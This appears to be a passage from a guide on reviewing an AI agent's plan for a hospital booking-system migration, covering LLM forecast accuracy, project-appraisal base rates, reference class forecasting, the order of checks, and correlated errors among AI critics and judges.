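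Five of the six models were roughly calibrated, with between 74.7% and 82.9% of results falling inside their 80% intervals. GPT-5.1 was overconfident, with only 65.3% inside. Errors tended to be larger when the intervals were wider, so a wide interval is a useful warning that the forecast may be far off.

An error of 0.053 standard deviations may be large for the hospital. When patients miss 8% of appointments, the standard deviation is √(0.08 × 0.92) ≈ 0.27, or 27 percentage points. Astra's median error would then be about 1.4 points and its average error about 2.7. The agent claims an effect of 2 points. If that forecast were off by the median error, the real effect would be about 0.6 or 3.4 points. Errors may be smaller for reminders, whose effects are probably modest, but Vivalt's averages don't show whether they are.

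Some results could still have leaked into the models' training data, although the models beat the average of the other papers even when Vivalt removed up to half of the papers, starting with those the models predicted best. A more serious limit is that economists had described these experiments carefully in advance. Models tended to do better with longer descriptions, and a one-line step in an agent's plan gives them much less information.

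### Tests on real policies

Policies are messier than experiments, where researchers set up the conditions they compare, and some policies have the opposite of their intended effect. In *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong*, Yanjie He (2026) collected 40 policies whose effects researchers had already measured, and sorted them by whether an informed layperson would expect the result. Thirteen were obvious, six ambiguous and 21 counter-intuitive. In one counter-intuitive case, daycare centres began to fine parents who collected their children late, and more parents came late because the fine had replaced a moral obligation with a price.

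Four models answered each question ten times under each of five prompts, for 8,000 trials in total. On the 26 cases where they had to choose between an increase, a decrease and no significant change, they were right 69% of the time. Accuracy hardly differed between obvious and counter-intuitive cases, but a gap appeared when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. This raised accuracy on counter-intuitive cases from 70% to 84%, while the published averages imply a rise from about 73% to 97% on the other cases. The daycare fine was one of the hardest cases, with 39% of answers correct overall.

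Asking again helped little because the models tended to repeat the same wrong answer. The wording of the prompt mattered much more. Telling the model that it was an experienced econometrician cut accuracy from 72% to 53%. Mentioning an invented consensus among analysts that the policy had no effect cut it to 34%, about the same as random guessing. A reviewer should therefore leave the agent's own estimate of 6% out of the prompt.

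These cases date from 1990 to 2020, and Yanjie He chose studies prominent enough to be in the training data. The test therefore measures how well models use studies they were probably trained on, which is easier than predicting an unknown result. GPT-5.2 got 94% of the 26 cases right, so this set may be easy for the newest models. The sorting is also partly one person's opinion, since three other people who checked it agreed only moderately.

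*No Note Is an Island* (Fan, Han and colleagues, 2026) studied one platform, the Chinese social network Weibo, which lets users attach fact-checking notes to posts. Weibo changed the rules for these notes five times between 2023 and 2025. One change was to pay users for approved notes. For each change, forecasters had to predict whether each of four measures of activity, such as the number of notes, would rise, fall or stay about the same, both in the first two weeks and in days 29 to 90. This made 40 questions.

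GPT-6 Astra answered 66.7% of the questions correctly, compared with an average of 50.0% for 12 human forecasters. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 53.3%, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 51.7% and Qwen3.6 39.2%. Astra's lead over the human average amounts to about seven questions, and the questions all concern five events. Those events happened before Astra's knowledge cutoff in April 2026, so its training data may include what followed.

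The models were much worse at predicting how events would unfold. Fan and colleagues used them to set up a simulation of daily activity, and its correlation with the real daily figures was between −0.10 and 0.16. At the hospital, a model might correctly predict fewer missed appointments over three months but not help staff choose which Monday needs an extra receptionist.

*InterveneBench* (Shi, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gave models the background to 744 published studies and had them design, for each one, a study that could measure the policy's effect. The best model tested on its own, GPT-5.1, scored 0.578 overall and chose the right kind of statistical model 49.3% of the time. These scores don't measure how well it would forecast the effect, but if the hospital's agent offers to design the trial of its own reminder, a statistician should check the design.

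### When simulated patients support a causal claim

Simulated patients are almost free, so the hospital may want to skip the trial. Many researchers check that a model reproduces some human results and then use it alone on related questions. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) draws on work by Jens Ludwig and colleagues to set out two conditions under which replacing people with a model gives valid results.

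The first condition is that the model's training data doesn't include the scenarios in question or others from the same population. Otherwise, its accuracy on the test scenarios may overstate its accuracy on new ones. A researcher can relax this condition by defining a complete list of scenarios and testing a random sample from it.

The second condition is that the model's errors don't distort the comparison. Suppose the model makes patients who get the reminder look 1 point more reliable than they are, and patients who don't get it 1 point less reliable. These errors average out to zero, but they make a real effect of 2 points look like 4. In a simulation that Hullman and colleagues cite, even labels that were 90% accurate biased the estimate by roughly 30%, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

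Hullman and colleagues doubt that anyone can establish the second condition in practice, because a researcher who could do so would no longer need the simulation. That seems right. They recommend simulation for exploratory work, such as finding confusing wording before a trial.

For a causal claim, they favour statistical calibration, which combines many predictions with a smaller number of real responses. In a simple form:

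estimated effect = predicted effect for all patients + (real effect − predicted effect) in the trial

If the model predicts a change of −4 points for all patients and −5 for those in the trial, but the real change in the trial is −3, the model's prediction for the trial was 2 points too low. Adding those 2 points to the prediction for all patients gives an estimate of −2. If the trial patients are a random sample of all patients, the real responses correct the model's bias. Good predictions make the estimate more precise, but the gain may be modest when behaviour varies a lot.

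The hospital still needs the trial, and the first clinic is too small for it. With 500 patients in each group, chance alone would produce a gap of at least 2 points about a quarter of the time. The hospital would need about 2,550 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 8% to 6%.

### Expected if adopted, or caused by adoption

A forecast of what will happen if a clinic adopts appointment reminders may differ from a forecast of what the reminders will cause. Suppose that, among 200 clinics of equal size, those that already have a problem with missed appointments are much more likely to send reminders.

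| Clinics | Missed without reminders | Missed with reminders | Clinics that send them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 with a problem | 11% | 8% | 80 |
| 100 without | 5% | 4% | 10 |

Appointment reminders reduce missed appointments at each of 200 clinics. If all the clinics sent them, patients would miss an average of 6% of appointments, and if none did, 8%. But patients miss an average of 7.6% at the 90 clinics that send reminders and 6.1% at the 110 that don't, so someone who knows only that a clinic has adopted reminders should expect a rate of 7.6%.

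Let *Y* be the percentage of appointments that patients miss. *Y*(1) is what *Y* would be at a clinic with reminders, and *Y*(0) is what it would be at the same clinic without them. E stands for the average.

- Conditional difference: E[*Y* | adopts] − E[*Y* | does not adopt] = 7.6 − 6.1 = +1.5 points
- Causal effect: E[*Y*(1)] − E[*Y*(0)] = 6 − 8 = −2 points

The signs differ because clinics that were already in trouble were more likely to adopt reminders. A manager staffing a clinic who knows only that it sends reminders needs the first kind of forecast, while a reviewer deciding whether to approve reminders needs the second. Comparing clinics within each row of the table gives the right answer here, but in practice other differences may also influence which clinics adopt reminders.

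Ashokkumar's experiments and 37 of Vivalt's 39 papers used random assignment, so those forecasts concern causal effects. The Weibo questions don't, because Fan and colleagues compared activity after each rule change with a projection of the earlier trend. That comparison accounts for a decline that was already under way, but not for anything else that happened at the same time. They say their data can't show what the changes caused.

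The hospital can reduce the confusion by describing a random choice in its question: "The hospital will draw lots among patients with an appointment in March. Half will get this text two days before their appointment. How many percentage points higher or lower will their missed-appointment rate be than the other half's? Give your average estimate and an 80% interval." The decision to send a reminder then carries no information about the patient. The question should also include the exact text, the type of clinic and the current missed-appointment rate of 8%.

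### What to take from a forecast of missed appointments

Ranking is the best-supported use. If the agent has written ten versions of the reminder, the model can pick three for a trial. Because the hospital is testing several versions, it might include one with an uncertain but possibly large effect. Vivalt found that selecting the top tenth of treatments by the upper end of the interval, instead of the average, changed 21% to 40% of the selections.

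The predicted direction of an effect is less reliable. Hullman and colleagues cite a test by Ziyan Cui and others on 156 published experiments, in which models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects but also found significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where people had shown none. A forecast that reminders will help is therefore only weak evidence that they will have any effect. If the agent proposed a £10 charge for missed appointments, the daycare fine would be a reason to distrust even a confident forecast. Claims about who benefits most need even more caution. According to *The AI interviewer*, GPT-4 recovered 76% of main effects in a similar set of experiments, but only 47% of interactions, where an effect depends on something else, such as a patient's age.

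The reviewer should plan for both ends of the interval rather than around a single figure for the effect. Suppose the model predicts a change of −2 points, with an 80% interval from −4 to +0.5. The share of missed appointments would then be between 4% and 8.5%. If a clinic books 108 people for 100 places, between 99 and 104 would arrive. If it books 106, between 97 and 102 would arrive, which may be easier to manage until the hospital has its own results. The interval covers the average result of a trial, so numbers on any one day will vary more, and about one trial average in five should fall outside its forecast interval anyway.

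The reviewer could approve the reminder for a random half of the first 5,100 patients with appointments in the new system, and record the agent's 6% and the model's interval before the first text goes out.

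## How accurate official appraisals of projects and policies have been

Governments have recorded forecasts for their projects and policies for decades. In many countries, officials can't approve a railway or a pollution rule without an ex ante appraisal, an official estimate of its costs and effects. Researchers have compared some of these appraisals with what happened afterwards. A reviewer can use their results as a base rate for how far off a careful estimate tends to be, although people, not AI systems, produced nearly all of the estimates.

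### Costs, delays and benefits of large projects

Bent Flyvbjerg and his colleagues compared the final costs of 258 transport projects in 20 countries, adjusted for inflation, with the budgets at the time of the decision to build. According to *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013), nine out of ten projects cost more than estimated, and the estimates had not improved in 70 years.

| Type of project | Number | Average cost overrun | Standard deviation |
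|---|---|---|---|
| Rail | 58 | 44.7% | 38.4 points |
| Bridges and tunnels | 33 | 33.8% | 62.4 points |
| Roads | 167 | 20.4% | 29.9 points |

The standard deviations are large. A rail project one standard deviation better than average still cost 6% more than planned, and one that was one standard deviation worse cost 83% more. A few very large overruns can also pull an average far above the typical result. In 2014, Atif Ansar, Flyvbjerg and colleagues reported that 245 large dams had cost an average of 96% more than estimated, but the median overrun was only 27%. The dams also took an average of 44% longer to build than planned.

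Forecasts of benefits were also inaccurate. *How (In)accurate Are Demand Forecasts in Public Works Projects?* (2013) compares forecast and actual traffic. On average, rail projects attracted 51.4% fewer passengers than forecast. About half of the road forecasts were wrong by more than 20%, but some were too high and others too low.

Suppose a railway is forecast to cost £1 billion and bring benefits worth £1.5 billion. With the average rail overrun, it would cost £1.447 billion. With the average shortfall in passengers, it would bring benefits of about £729 million, if benefits are proportional to passengers. Each pound spent would then bring about 50p of benefit instead of the forecast £1.50. The two averages come from different sets of projects, so this is only a rough illustration.

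Later data cover more kinds of project. Flyvbjerg and Dirk Bester studied costs and benefits together in a sample of 2,062 public investments in 104 countries, according to Conversable Economist's *Infrastructure projects history of understated costs and overstated benefits* (2021). Flyvbjerg's database has since grown to 16,000 projects, according to Construction Briefing's *Megaprojects*. Nuclear power stations, hydroelectric dams and the Olympics have some of the worst records, while roads, wind farms and solar farms do better. Overall, 91.5% of projects went over budget, over schedule or both, and fewer than 1% met their targets for cost, time and benefits, according to Flyvbjerg's recent book, as reported in strategy+business' *Why do large projects go over budget?* As recently as June 2025, Britain's transport secretary told Parliament that she saw no way for the HS2 railway to open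 by 2033 as planned.

### Why projects cost more than their estimates

Optimism is one explanation for inaccurate appraisals. Planners picture how their own project will go and give little attention to how similar projects went. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) also considers the possibility that promoters deliberately understate costs to win approval.

There is good evidence that incentives have skewed some official estimates. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999) gives the example of Robert Moses, who built much of New York's infrastructure between the 1920s and the 1960s. He is said to have routinely given legislators a low figure, started construction and then returned for more money, by which point they were too embarrassed to stop the project. The paper also cites a study of rail schemes in eight American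 cities by Don Pickrell, who thought that the large errors in cost and ridership forecasts came from federal subsidies that rewarded expensive projects.

Flyvbjerg's 2002 paper, *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects: Error or Lie?*, attributes the underestimates to lying. It argues that honest mistakes would have shrunk as planners learned, and would have included overestimates too. But optimism can also consistently bias estimates in one direction for decades, so the figures alone can't prove dishonesty.

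Other researchers look at what happens after approval. *Why are Megaprojects, Including Nuclear Power Plants, Delivered Overbudget and Late?* (2018) contrasts Flyvbjerg's views with those of Edward Merrow, who stresses poor preparation, and Peter Love, who stresses changes of scope and work that has to be redone. If a city adds two stations to a railway during construction, part of the "overrun" is the cost of those stations, which the estimate didn't include.

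Selection can produce overruns even if every estimator is honest and unbiased, because projects with accidentally low estimates are more likely to win approval. These explanations are compatible with each other. Underestimates aren't inevitable, though. Harrington and colleagues mention a study of American water projects in which officials tended to overestimate costs.

A reviewer can guard against several causes at once. For example, the hospital could ask someone with no stake in the new booking system to estimate its cost, and keep a separate record of anything it adds to the plan after approval.

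### The dispute over the overrun figures

In 2018, Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui called the findings of this research "fake news". They argued that researchers should measure overruns from the budget at the signing of the contract rather than the budget at the decision to build. The contract budget is set later and would give smaller overruns. Love's own study of 276 Australian projects had found an average overrun of about 12% above the contract value. They also objected that the 258 projects were not a representative sample, and that a proper one would have needed 383.

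Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2018), in *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun*, replied that the right starting point for measuring an overrun depends on the question. The contract budget suits a study of how well builders perform, but a study of whether decision-makers had accurate information has to use the estimate they had when they decided. That estimate is also the right one for anyone reviewing a plan before approval, although later changes of scope then count towards the overrun.

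Flyvbjerg and colleagues correctly pointed out that the required sample size hardly depends on how many projects exist in the world. They had admitted in 2002 that their sample was probably unrepresentative, but they think it makes overruns look too small, partly because managers of the worst projects have reason to withhold their figures. This is plausible, but statistical significance doesn't correct for an unrepresentative sample, and outsiders can't easily check the data because many of the sources insisted on confidentiality. There is strong evidence that large overruns are common, but the exact averages are less trustworthy.

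### How regulators' forecasts turned out

US agencies have to estimate the costs and benefits of major regulations before issuing them. Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (2000), in *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates*, compared forecast and actual costs for 28 rules, mostly on the environment and workplace safety. The White House budget office reviewed 47 rules from 1975 to 1996 in its *2005 Report to Congress on the Costs and Benefits of Federal Regulations* (2005). Morgenstern (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation*, compiled nine newer case studies, with 34 comparisons of costs or benefits. All three reviews counted an estimate as accurate if it was within roughly 25% of the later figure.

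| Review | Costs too high | Costs too low | Benefits too high | Benefits too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000, 28 rules | 14 | 3 | Not counted | Not counted |
| 2005, 47 rules | 16 | 12 | 19 | 2 |
| 2018, 34 comparisons | 10 | 2 | 10 | 6 |

Agencies overestimated costs more often than they underestimated them, the reverse of what Flyvbjerg found for projects. They overestimated benefits too. In the 2005 review, the forecast ratio of benefits to costs was too high for 22 rules, too low for 14 and accurate for 11. The estimated cost of a pesticide restriction on strawberries was 24 times too high. For an extra brake light on cars, the estimated benefits were eight times too high and the estimated costs were half the actual costs, although the light was still well worth having.

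These counts are less reliable than they look. Fifteen rules appear in both the 2000 and 2005 studies. Twelve of the 18 accurate benefit estimates in the 2005 study concern pesticide bans, which are accurate by definition because the benefit is that farmers stop using the pesticide. Nine of Morgenstern's ten overestimates of cost come from two sets of rules or grants, on household appliances and water treatment. Researchers also tend to study rules for which data are easy to get, and the 47 rules were less than a tenth of the major ones from that period.

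Even the "actual" figures are partly estimates, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the rule. In 2000, the US workplace safety agency forecast that a rule on strain injuries would reduce them from 647,344 to 517,344 a year within ten years. Congress overturned the rule in 2001, but the number still fell to 435,180 by 2003. If the rule had stayed in force, an evaluator might have credited it with the whole fall.

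More recent work focuses more on the causes of errors than on their direction. *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2021) examined 28 studies of 13 environmental rules. For nearly 70% of the rules, firms complied in ways substantially different from what the agency had expected. Few of the studies measured a rule's total cost, so this finding about how firms complied is more reliable than any estimate of the average error in predicted costs.

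### Why the errors run in opposite directions

A government and its builders both want a project to go ahead, so neither has much reason to point out that a cost estimate is too low. Firms subject to a regulation, by contrast, complain loudly if the agency underestimates what they will pay, but have little reason to object if it overestimates. Agencies may also choose cautious figures because they expect to defend them in court.

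Firms can also look for cheaper ways to comply once a rule is in force. When the US government limited a pesticide residue in beef, it relied on an estimate that farmers would have to destroy at least 17,000 cattle. Farmers changed their practices and had to destroy only three cows. Analysts assumed that equipment for removing sulphur dioxide from power station smoke would capture 80% to 85% of the gas, but it captured about 95%. Harrington and colleagues say they are puzzled that new technology doesn't also bring better results than forecast in public construction.

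Some forecasts of a rule's total cost are too high because the rule achieves less than the agency expected. Suppose an agency expects 100 factories to install filters at £200,000 each, for a total of £20 million. If only 60 do so, the total is £12 million. The agency forecast the price per filter correctly, but the air is dirtier than it promised. In the 2000 study, the two main US agencies' forecasts of cost per unit were too high about as often as they were too low, so errors of this kind explain much of the gap between forecast and actual total costs.

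In the hospital's plan, the agent's estimate for the import resembles a construction budget, because staff have to finish the job even if it exceeds the estimate. Its estimate for the reminder texts is more like a regulator's forecast, because it depends on how patients respond. If few patients reply, staff will spend less time than planned on answering them, but the texts will also have done less good. A reviewer should therefore check what the hospital gained before treating any saving as good news.

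### Audits of environmental impact statements

An environmental impact statement predicts what a project will do to its surroundings, such as how much a mine will pollute a river. Auditors have found that many of these predictions can't be checked. In the 1980s, Ronald Bisset and colleagues went through 791 predictions for four British developments, including two oil terminals and a reservoir. They could test only 77, because the others were too vague, the developers had changed the design, or nobody had taken suitable measurements. Of those 77 predictions, 57 were probably accurate.

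In 1987, Paul Culhane and colleagues audited 239 forecasts from 29 American environmental impact statements. Most contained no number, and a forecast such as "minor effects on fish" is compatible with so many outcomes that it can hardly be wrong. Few of the forecasts were clearly wrong, but fewer than 30% of the actual impacts could be called close to the forecast without qualification.

In an audit published in 1991, Ralf Buckley found adequate monitoring data for only about 3% of Australian environmental impact statements. He tested only numerical predictions and scored each by dividing the smaller of the predicted and actual values by the larger. The average score was 44%, so these predictions were typically wrong by a factor of about two. Where the impact was worse than predicted, the average was only 33%. Projects with good monitoring are probably better run than most, so accuracy across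 all projects may be lower.

Agencies still don't always quantify the costs and benefits of their rules. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Managing Uncertainty in Benefit-Cost Analysis* cites a 2025 report by the US budget office on 30 major rules, 36.7% of which had no figure for either costs or benefits. Some effects can't sensibly be quantified in advance. Kay and Migueis (2025), in *How to Design Rules for Ex-Post Evaluation*, recommend designing a rule so that researchers can measure such effects after it comes into force.

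A reviewer can apply the same idea to the agent's plan. "Some patients may experience disruption" is true of any change to a hospital, so the reviewer could ask the agent to replace it with a specific prediction, such as "By the end of week 4, no more than 10 of the first clinic's 1,000 patients will have reported a missing or incorrect appointment." The plan also has to name the person who will count the reports, because the prediction is only useful if someone measures the result.

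### Reference class forecasting

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman once worked with a team writing a school curriculum. Its members expected to finish in 18 to 30 months. Kahneman asked a colleague how long similar teams had taken. The colleague recalled that about 40% had never finished and that the rest had taken at least seven years. Kahneman's team took eight years. The colleague had known these facts but had not used them in his own estimate.

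Reference class forecasting makes that question into a procedure:

1. Find completed projects of the same kind. *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* (2019), about a Canadian hydroelectric scheme, gives 20 to 30 as the usual minimum.
2. For each one, calculate how far the final cost exceeded the estimate at approval, and sort the results from lowest to highest.
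3. Decide how much risk of an overrun is acceptable. For a 20% risk, find the overrun that only a fifth of the projects exceeded.
4. Add this percentage, called the uplift, to the new estimate. Change it only if there is hard evidence that the new project is safer or riskier than the others, because otherwise optimism creeps back in.

*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) describes the first practical use, in Britain in 2004, when Flyvbjerg and the consultancy COWI calculated uplifts for the Department for Transport:

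| Acceptable risk of an overrun | Roads | Rail | Bridges and tunnels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15% | 40% | 23% |
| 20% | 32% | 57% | 55% |
| 10% | 45% | 68% | 83% |

An early application was a planned tram line in Edinburgh. The basic estimate was £255 million, and the promoters had added about 25% for unexpected costs, bringing the total to roughly £320 million. With the rail uplifts, the budget would be £357 million (£255 million × 1.40) for a 50% risk of an overrun, or £400 million (£255 million × 1.57) for a 20% risk. The promoters' allowance therefore gave the project less than an even chance of staying within budget. The city later built a different route, combining parts of two planned lines, for £776 million. Because the route changed, that figure isn't a fair test of the forecast, but it gives little reason to think the uplift was too high.

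### Whether the method improves forecasts

*Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) claims that reference class forecasting "has proven more accurate than conventional forecasting". Because no comparable infrastructure examples existed yet, it illustrates the method with Kahneman's anecdote about a curriculum project, and one anecdote is weak support for the claim.

*Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* (2017) reports a better test, on 18 completed projects. For each project, the researchers calculated uplifts from the other 17 and checked whether these would have covered that project's cost. The uplift for a 50% risk of overrun was large enough in 9 of the 18 cases, and the uplift for a 20% risk in 14, or 78%. These results are close to the targets of 50% and 80%. With so few projects, though, the true figure for the second uplift could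 be from about 52% to 94%.

In 2016, Jordy Batselier and Mario Vanhoucke used data from real projects to compare reference class forecasting with two conventional methods, one that simulated many possible versions of a project and one that extrapolated from its progress so far. Reference class forecasting did best at predicting both cost and time.

These tests show that past overruns can help predict other past overruns. They don't show what happens once planners expect an uplift. A promoter could lower the basic estimate to compensate, or a builder could spend the extra money because it is available. The uplifts are based on projects whose planners did not expect one, so they may not hold for planners who do, which is the problem Lucas identified in economic policy. An uplift also makes a budget more realistic without making the project cheaper or better.

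### Choosing a class for an AI-generated plan

The agent that wrote a plan may not have a long record of earlier plans, but a reviewer can still classify the plan by the work it involves. Moving 400,000 records between two booking systems is much the same work whether an agent or an IT manager wrote the plan, so earlier migrations are a reasonable starting point for a forecast.

A narrow class contains projects that are more alike, but fewer of them. "Hospitals of this size that replaced this booking system last year" may contain only two. The reviewer can widen the class one feature at a time, such as by adding other years, then other suppliers, then other hospital software, until it has at least 20 cases. The class should include abandoned projects, which are easy to miss because they have no final cost. If two sensible classes give very different forecasts, the reviewer should report both,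 because choosing the more comfortable one would bias the result.

The estimate should include the agent's own record as soon as there is one. Suppose the hospital finds 20 earlier migrations, three of which lost or damaged enough appointments to need a major repair. The agent has written five plans for other systems, and two had a flaw of similar severity. Counting all 25 equally gives 5/25, or 20%. If the reviewer considers an earlier migration only half as informative about this agent as one of its own plans, the result is (1.5 + 2) / (10 + 5), or 23%. The reviewer has to judge what weight to use, but here the choice makes little difference.

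### What the record of IT projects implies for the hospital

Suppose the agent estimates that the new booking system will cost £600,000. Two sets of results for IT projects are relevant:

| Source of the figures | Projects in the bad tail | Average overrun in the tail | Cost of the hospital's project with that overrun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2011 | About 1 in 6 | 200% | £1.8 million |
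| Flyvbjerg and Gardner's book | 18% (overruns above 50%) | 447% | £3.3 million |

The 2011 study of 1,471 IT projects found an average cost overrun of 27%. The worst sixth of the projects contributed about 33 percentage points to that average, so the rest must have averaged about 8% under budget. Most IT projects therefore go reasonably well. In *When IT Projects Go Wild*, Percival notes that the share of IT projects with large overruns, 18%, is near the middle among project types, and that IT stands out because its large overruns are so extreme.

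*The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* compares 23 types of project by α, a measure of how quickly overruns become rarer as they get larger. When α is 1, an overrun twice as large is half as common. At 1 or below, the distribution has no finite average, so the average of a sample tends to keep rising as researchers add more projects. IT was the only type in that range. Real overruns are limited because organisations eventually cancel projects, but the reviewer still shouldn't expect any single uplift to cover the risk.

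Adding 27% would raise the hospital's budget to £762,000, which is more than most such projects need but far too little for those with the largest overruns. A spending limit at each stage would be more useful. The reviewer could approve £150,000 for the import and the first clinic, and require a new decision if the money runs out before that clinic's bookings work. *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* also recommends dividing projects into modules. The overrun figures may be too pessimistic for the hospital, because the projects in the 2011 study were much larger, costing $167 million on average.

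The reviewer can also use the 20 earlier migrations to forecast delay. Suppose half of them finished no more than five weeks late and four finished more than 12 weeks late. If the hospital accepts a 20% risk of a longer delay, it should allow 12 extra weeks. The reordered plan cancels the old system's licence in week 20, so the reviewer should have the hospital keep the licence until week 32. The extra fees are small compared with the harm of losing the old system while half the clinics still depend on it.

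## Turning several assessments into a decision

The reviewer could run every check on every step of the hospital's plan. Some of that work would go to steps that staff can easily undo, and some to a version of the plan that the reviewer would already have sent back after an easier check. The order of the checks therefore affects how much work the review takes. The reviewer then has to combine the results into a decision on each step.

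### Which check to run first

Suppose a plan has to pass every check, and the reviewer sends it back at the first failure. For each check, divide the cost by the chance that the plan fails it, and start with the lowest result. *Sequential testing problem* (2025), a review of research on ordering tests, gives this as the best order. *A Comparison of Decision Analysis and Expert Rules for Sequential Diagnosis* (2013) derives the same rule for finding the one faulty part in a broken machine. With invented figures for the hospital:

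| Check | Cost | Chance that the plan fails it | Cost divided by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic | £50 | 15% | £333 |
| Premortem | £300 | 30% | £1,000 |
| Rehearsal on a copy | £4,000 | 40% | £10,000 |

In this order, the checks cost £50 + 0.85 × £300 + 0.85 × 0.70 × £4,000 = £2,685 on average, compared with £4,201 in the opposite order. A £20 check that only one plan in 100 fails would have a ratio of £2,000, so it belongs after the premortem even though it is the cheapest of the four.

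The rule assumes that the checks' results are independent and that their order doesn't change the resources each one needs. It also doesn't account for false alarms. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) separates exact checks, which are always right when they report a failure, from comparisons with an imperfect reference, which produce all the false alarms. If two checks have similar ratios, the exact one should run first.

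How much checking a step needs depends mostly on how much harm a mistake could do and whether anyone could undo it. *RAILS* (2026), a proposal for commerce between AI agents, sets the amount of verification from a score that includes the value at risk, the ambiguity of the task, the agent's history and irreversibility. At the hospital, someone should test that the backup can be restored before the database is deleted, but the colour of the new booking button needs no advance check because it can easily be changed if anyone complains.

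### Three checks with one blind spot

Suppose each of three checks misses 20% of serious flaws. If their misses were independent, only 0.2³ = 0.8% of serious flaws would get past all three. Now suppose that 10% of serious flaws are invisible to all three checks, perhaps because they all rely on an inventory that leaves out the transport service. Each check must then miss about 11.1% of the other flaws to miss 20% overall. The share that gets past all three is:

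0.10 + 0.90 × 0.111³ ≈ 10.1%

However many checks of this kind the hospital adds, the share can't fall below 10%.

This can reverse the decision. The reference class and the agent's own record suggested a chance of about 20% that the plan has a serious flaw. Suppose the plan passes all three checks and, to keep the arithmetic simple, that sound plans always pass. The remaining chance of a flaw is:

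- with independent misses, 0.2 × 0.008 / (0.2 × 0.008 + 0.8) ≈ 0.2%
- with the shared blind spot, 0.2 × 0.101 / (0.2 × 0.101 + 0.8) ≈ 2.5%

With the hospital's costs, the break-even point is just under 1%. The reviewer should approve the plan in the first case but not in the second, even though the three reports look the same in both.

### How often language models make the same mistake

Critics from different companies may provide less independent checks than expected, because their models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choice. More accurate models shared more errors, even if they came from different companies. A Google model and one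 from Writer gave the same answer to more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong, and the researchers knew of no published connection between them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that mistakes become more similar as models improve.

One way to express this is the number of independent votes that would carry as much information as the panel. For *k* models whose errors have an average correlation of *r*, it is:

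*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate to each other. Their errors had a correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time.

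Newer models still seem to have this problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which makes the three worth about 1.4 independent votes. The correlation between the errors of leading models and those of small open-weight models was only 0.07. Adding five of the small models to six leading ones raised the number of effective votes from 1.9 to 3.8. However, the majority verdict of this mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the original three, because the small models were much less accurate.

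Different models also tend to make similar errors when they forecast. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. If three models all predict that reminders will cut missed appointments, the hospital has little more evidence than one model's prediction would provide.

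Extra models can help even when they share some errors. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) tested 48 programs that AI agents had written from the same specification. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million test cases, when about 115 were expected by chance. Yet taking the majority answer of three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, so a fourth program would probably have failed there too.

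None of these studies had models look for flaws in plans, so the hospital can't take its 10% figure for the blind spot from them. But they are good evidence against assuming the blind spot is zero.

### Choosing a check that differs in kind

In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) found that models shared fewer failures when their writing differed more in structure, as measured with a file-compression program. This might help a reviewer choose a second model, but a check that uses different evidence is likely to add more. Two critics with the same inventory will both miss whatever it omits. The web server's log or a receptionist's memory could reveal the omission because neither depends on the inventory.

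The hospital can measure how much two checks' misses overlap by planting 20 faults. If each check misses four and the misses are independent, about one fault should get past both. If three get past both, the second check has caught only one of the four faults that the first missed.

A majority vote is a poor way to combine such checks. If the rehearsal loses 300 appointments, two favourable critics shouldn't override that result. Even among similar models, the minority may be right. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority verdict of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, but at least one model was right on 98.4%. The reviewer should therefore investigate every specific objection and send the plan back if staff confirm a serious one. Rejecting plans over unconfirmed objections would block too many sound ones. If three independent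 checks each wrongly flag 10% of sound plans, 27% of sound plans will get at least one flag.

### The optimiser's curse

The agent may offer ten plans and recommend the one with the highest estimated benefit. That estimate is probably too high, even if the agent doesn't tend to exaggerate, because a plan is more likely to rank first if its benefit has been overestimated. Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006).

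Let μᵢ be the true value of plan *i* and *V*ᵢ an unbiased estimate of it. Call the plan with the highest estimate *c* and the plan that is really best *b*. Then *V*c ≥ *V*b, because the reviewer chose *c*, and μc ≤ μb, because *b* is best. It follows that:

*V*c − μc ≥ *V*b − μb

The right-hand side averages zero, so the left-hand side, the overstatement, averages zero or more. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, reproduces Smith and Winkler's figures for equally good plans with independent, normally distributed errors:

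| Number of plans | Average overstatement, in standard deviations of the error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |

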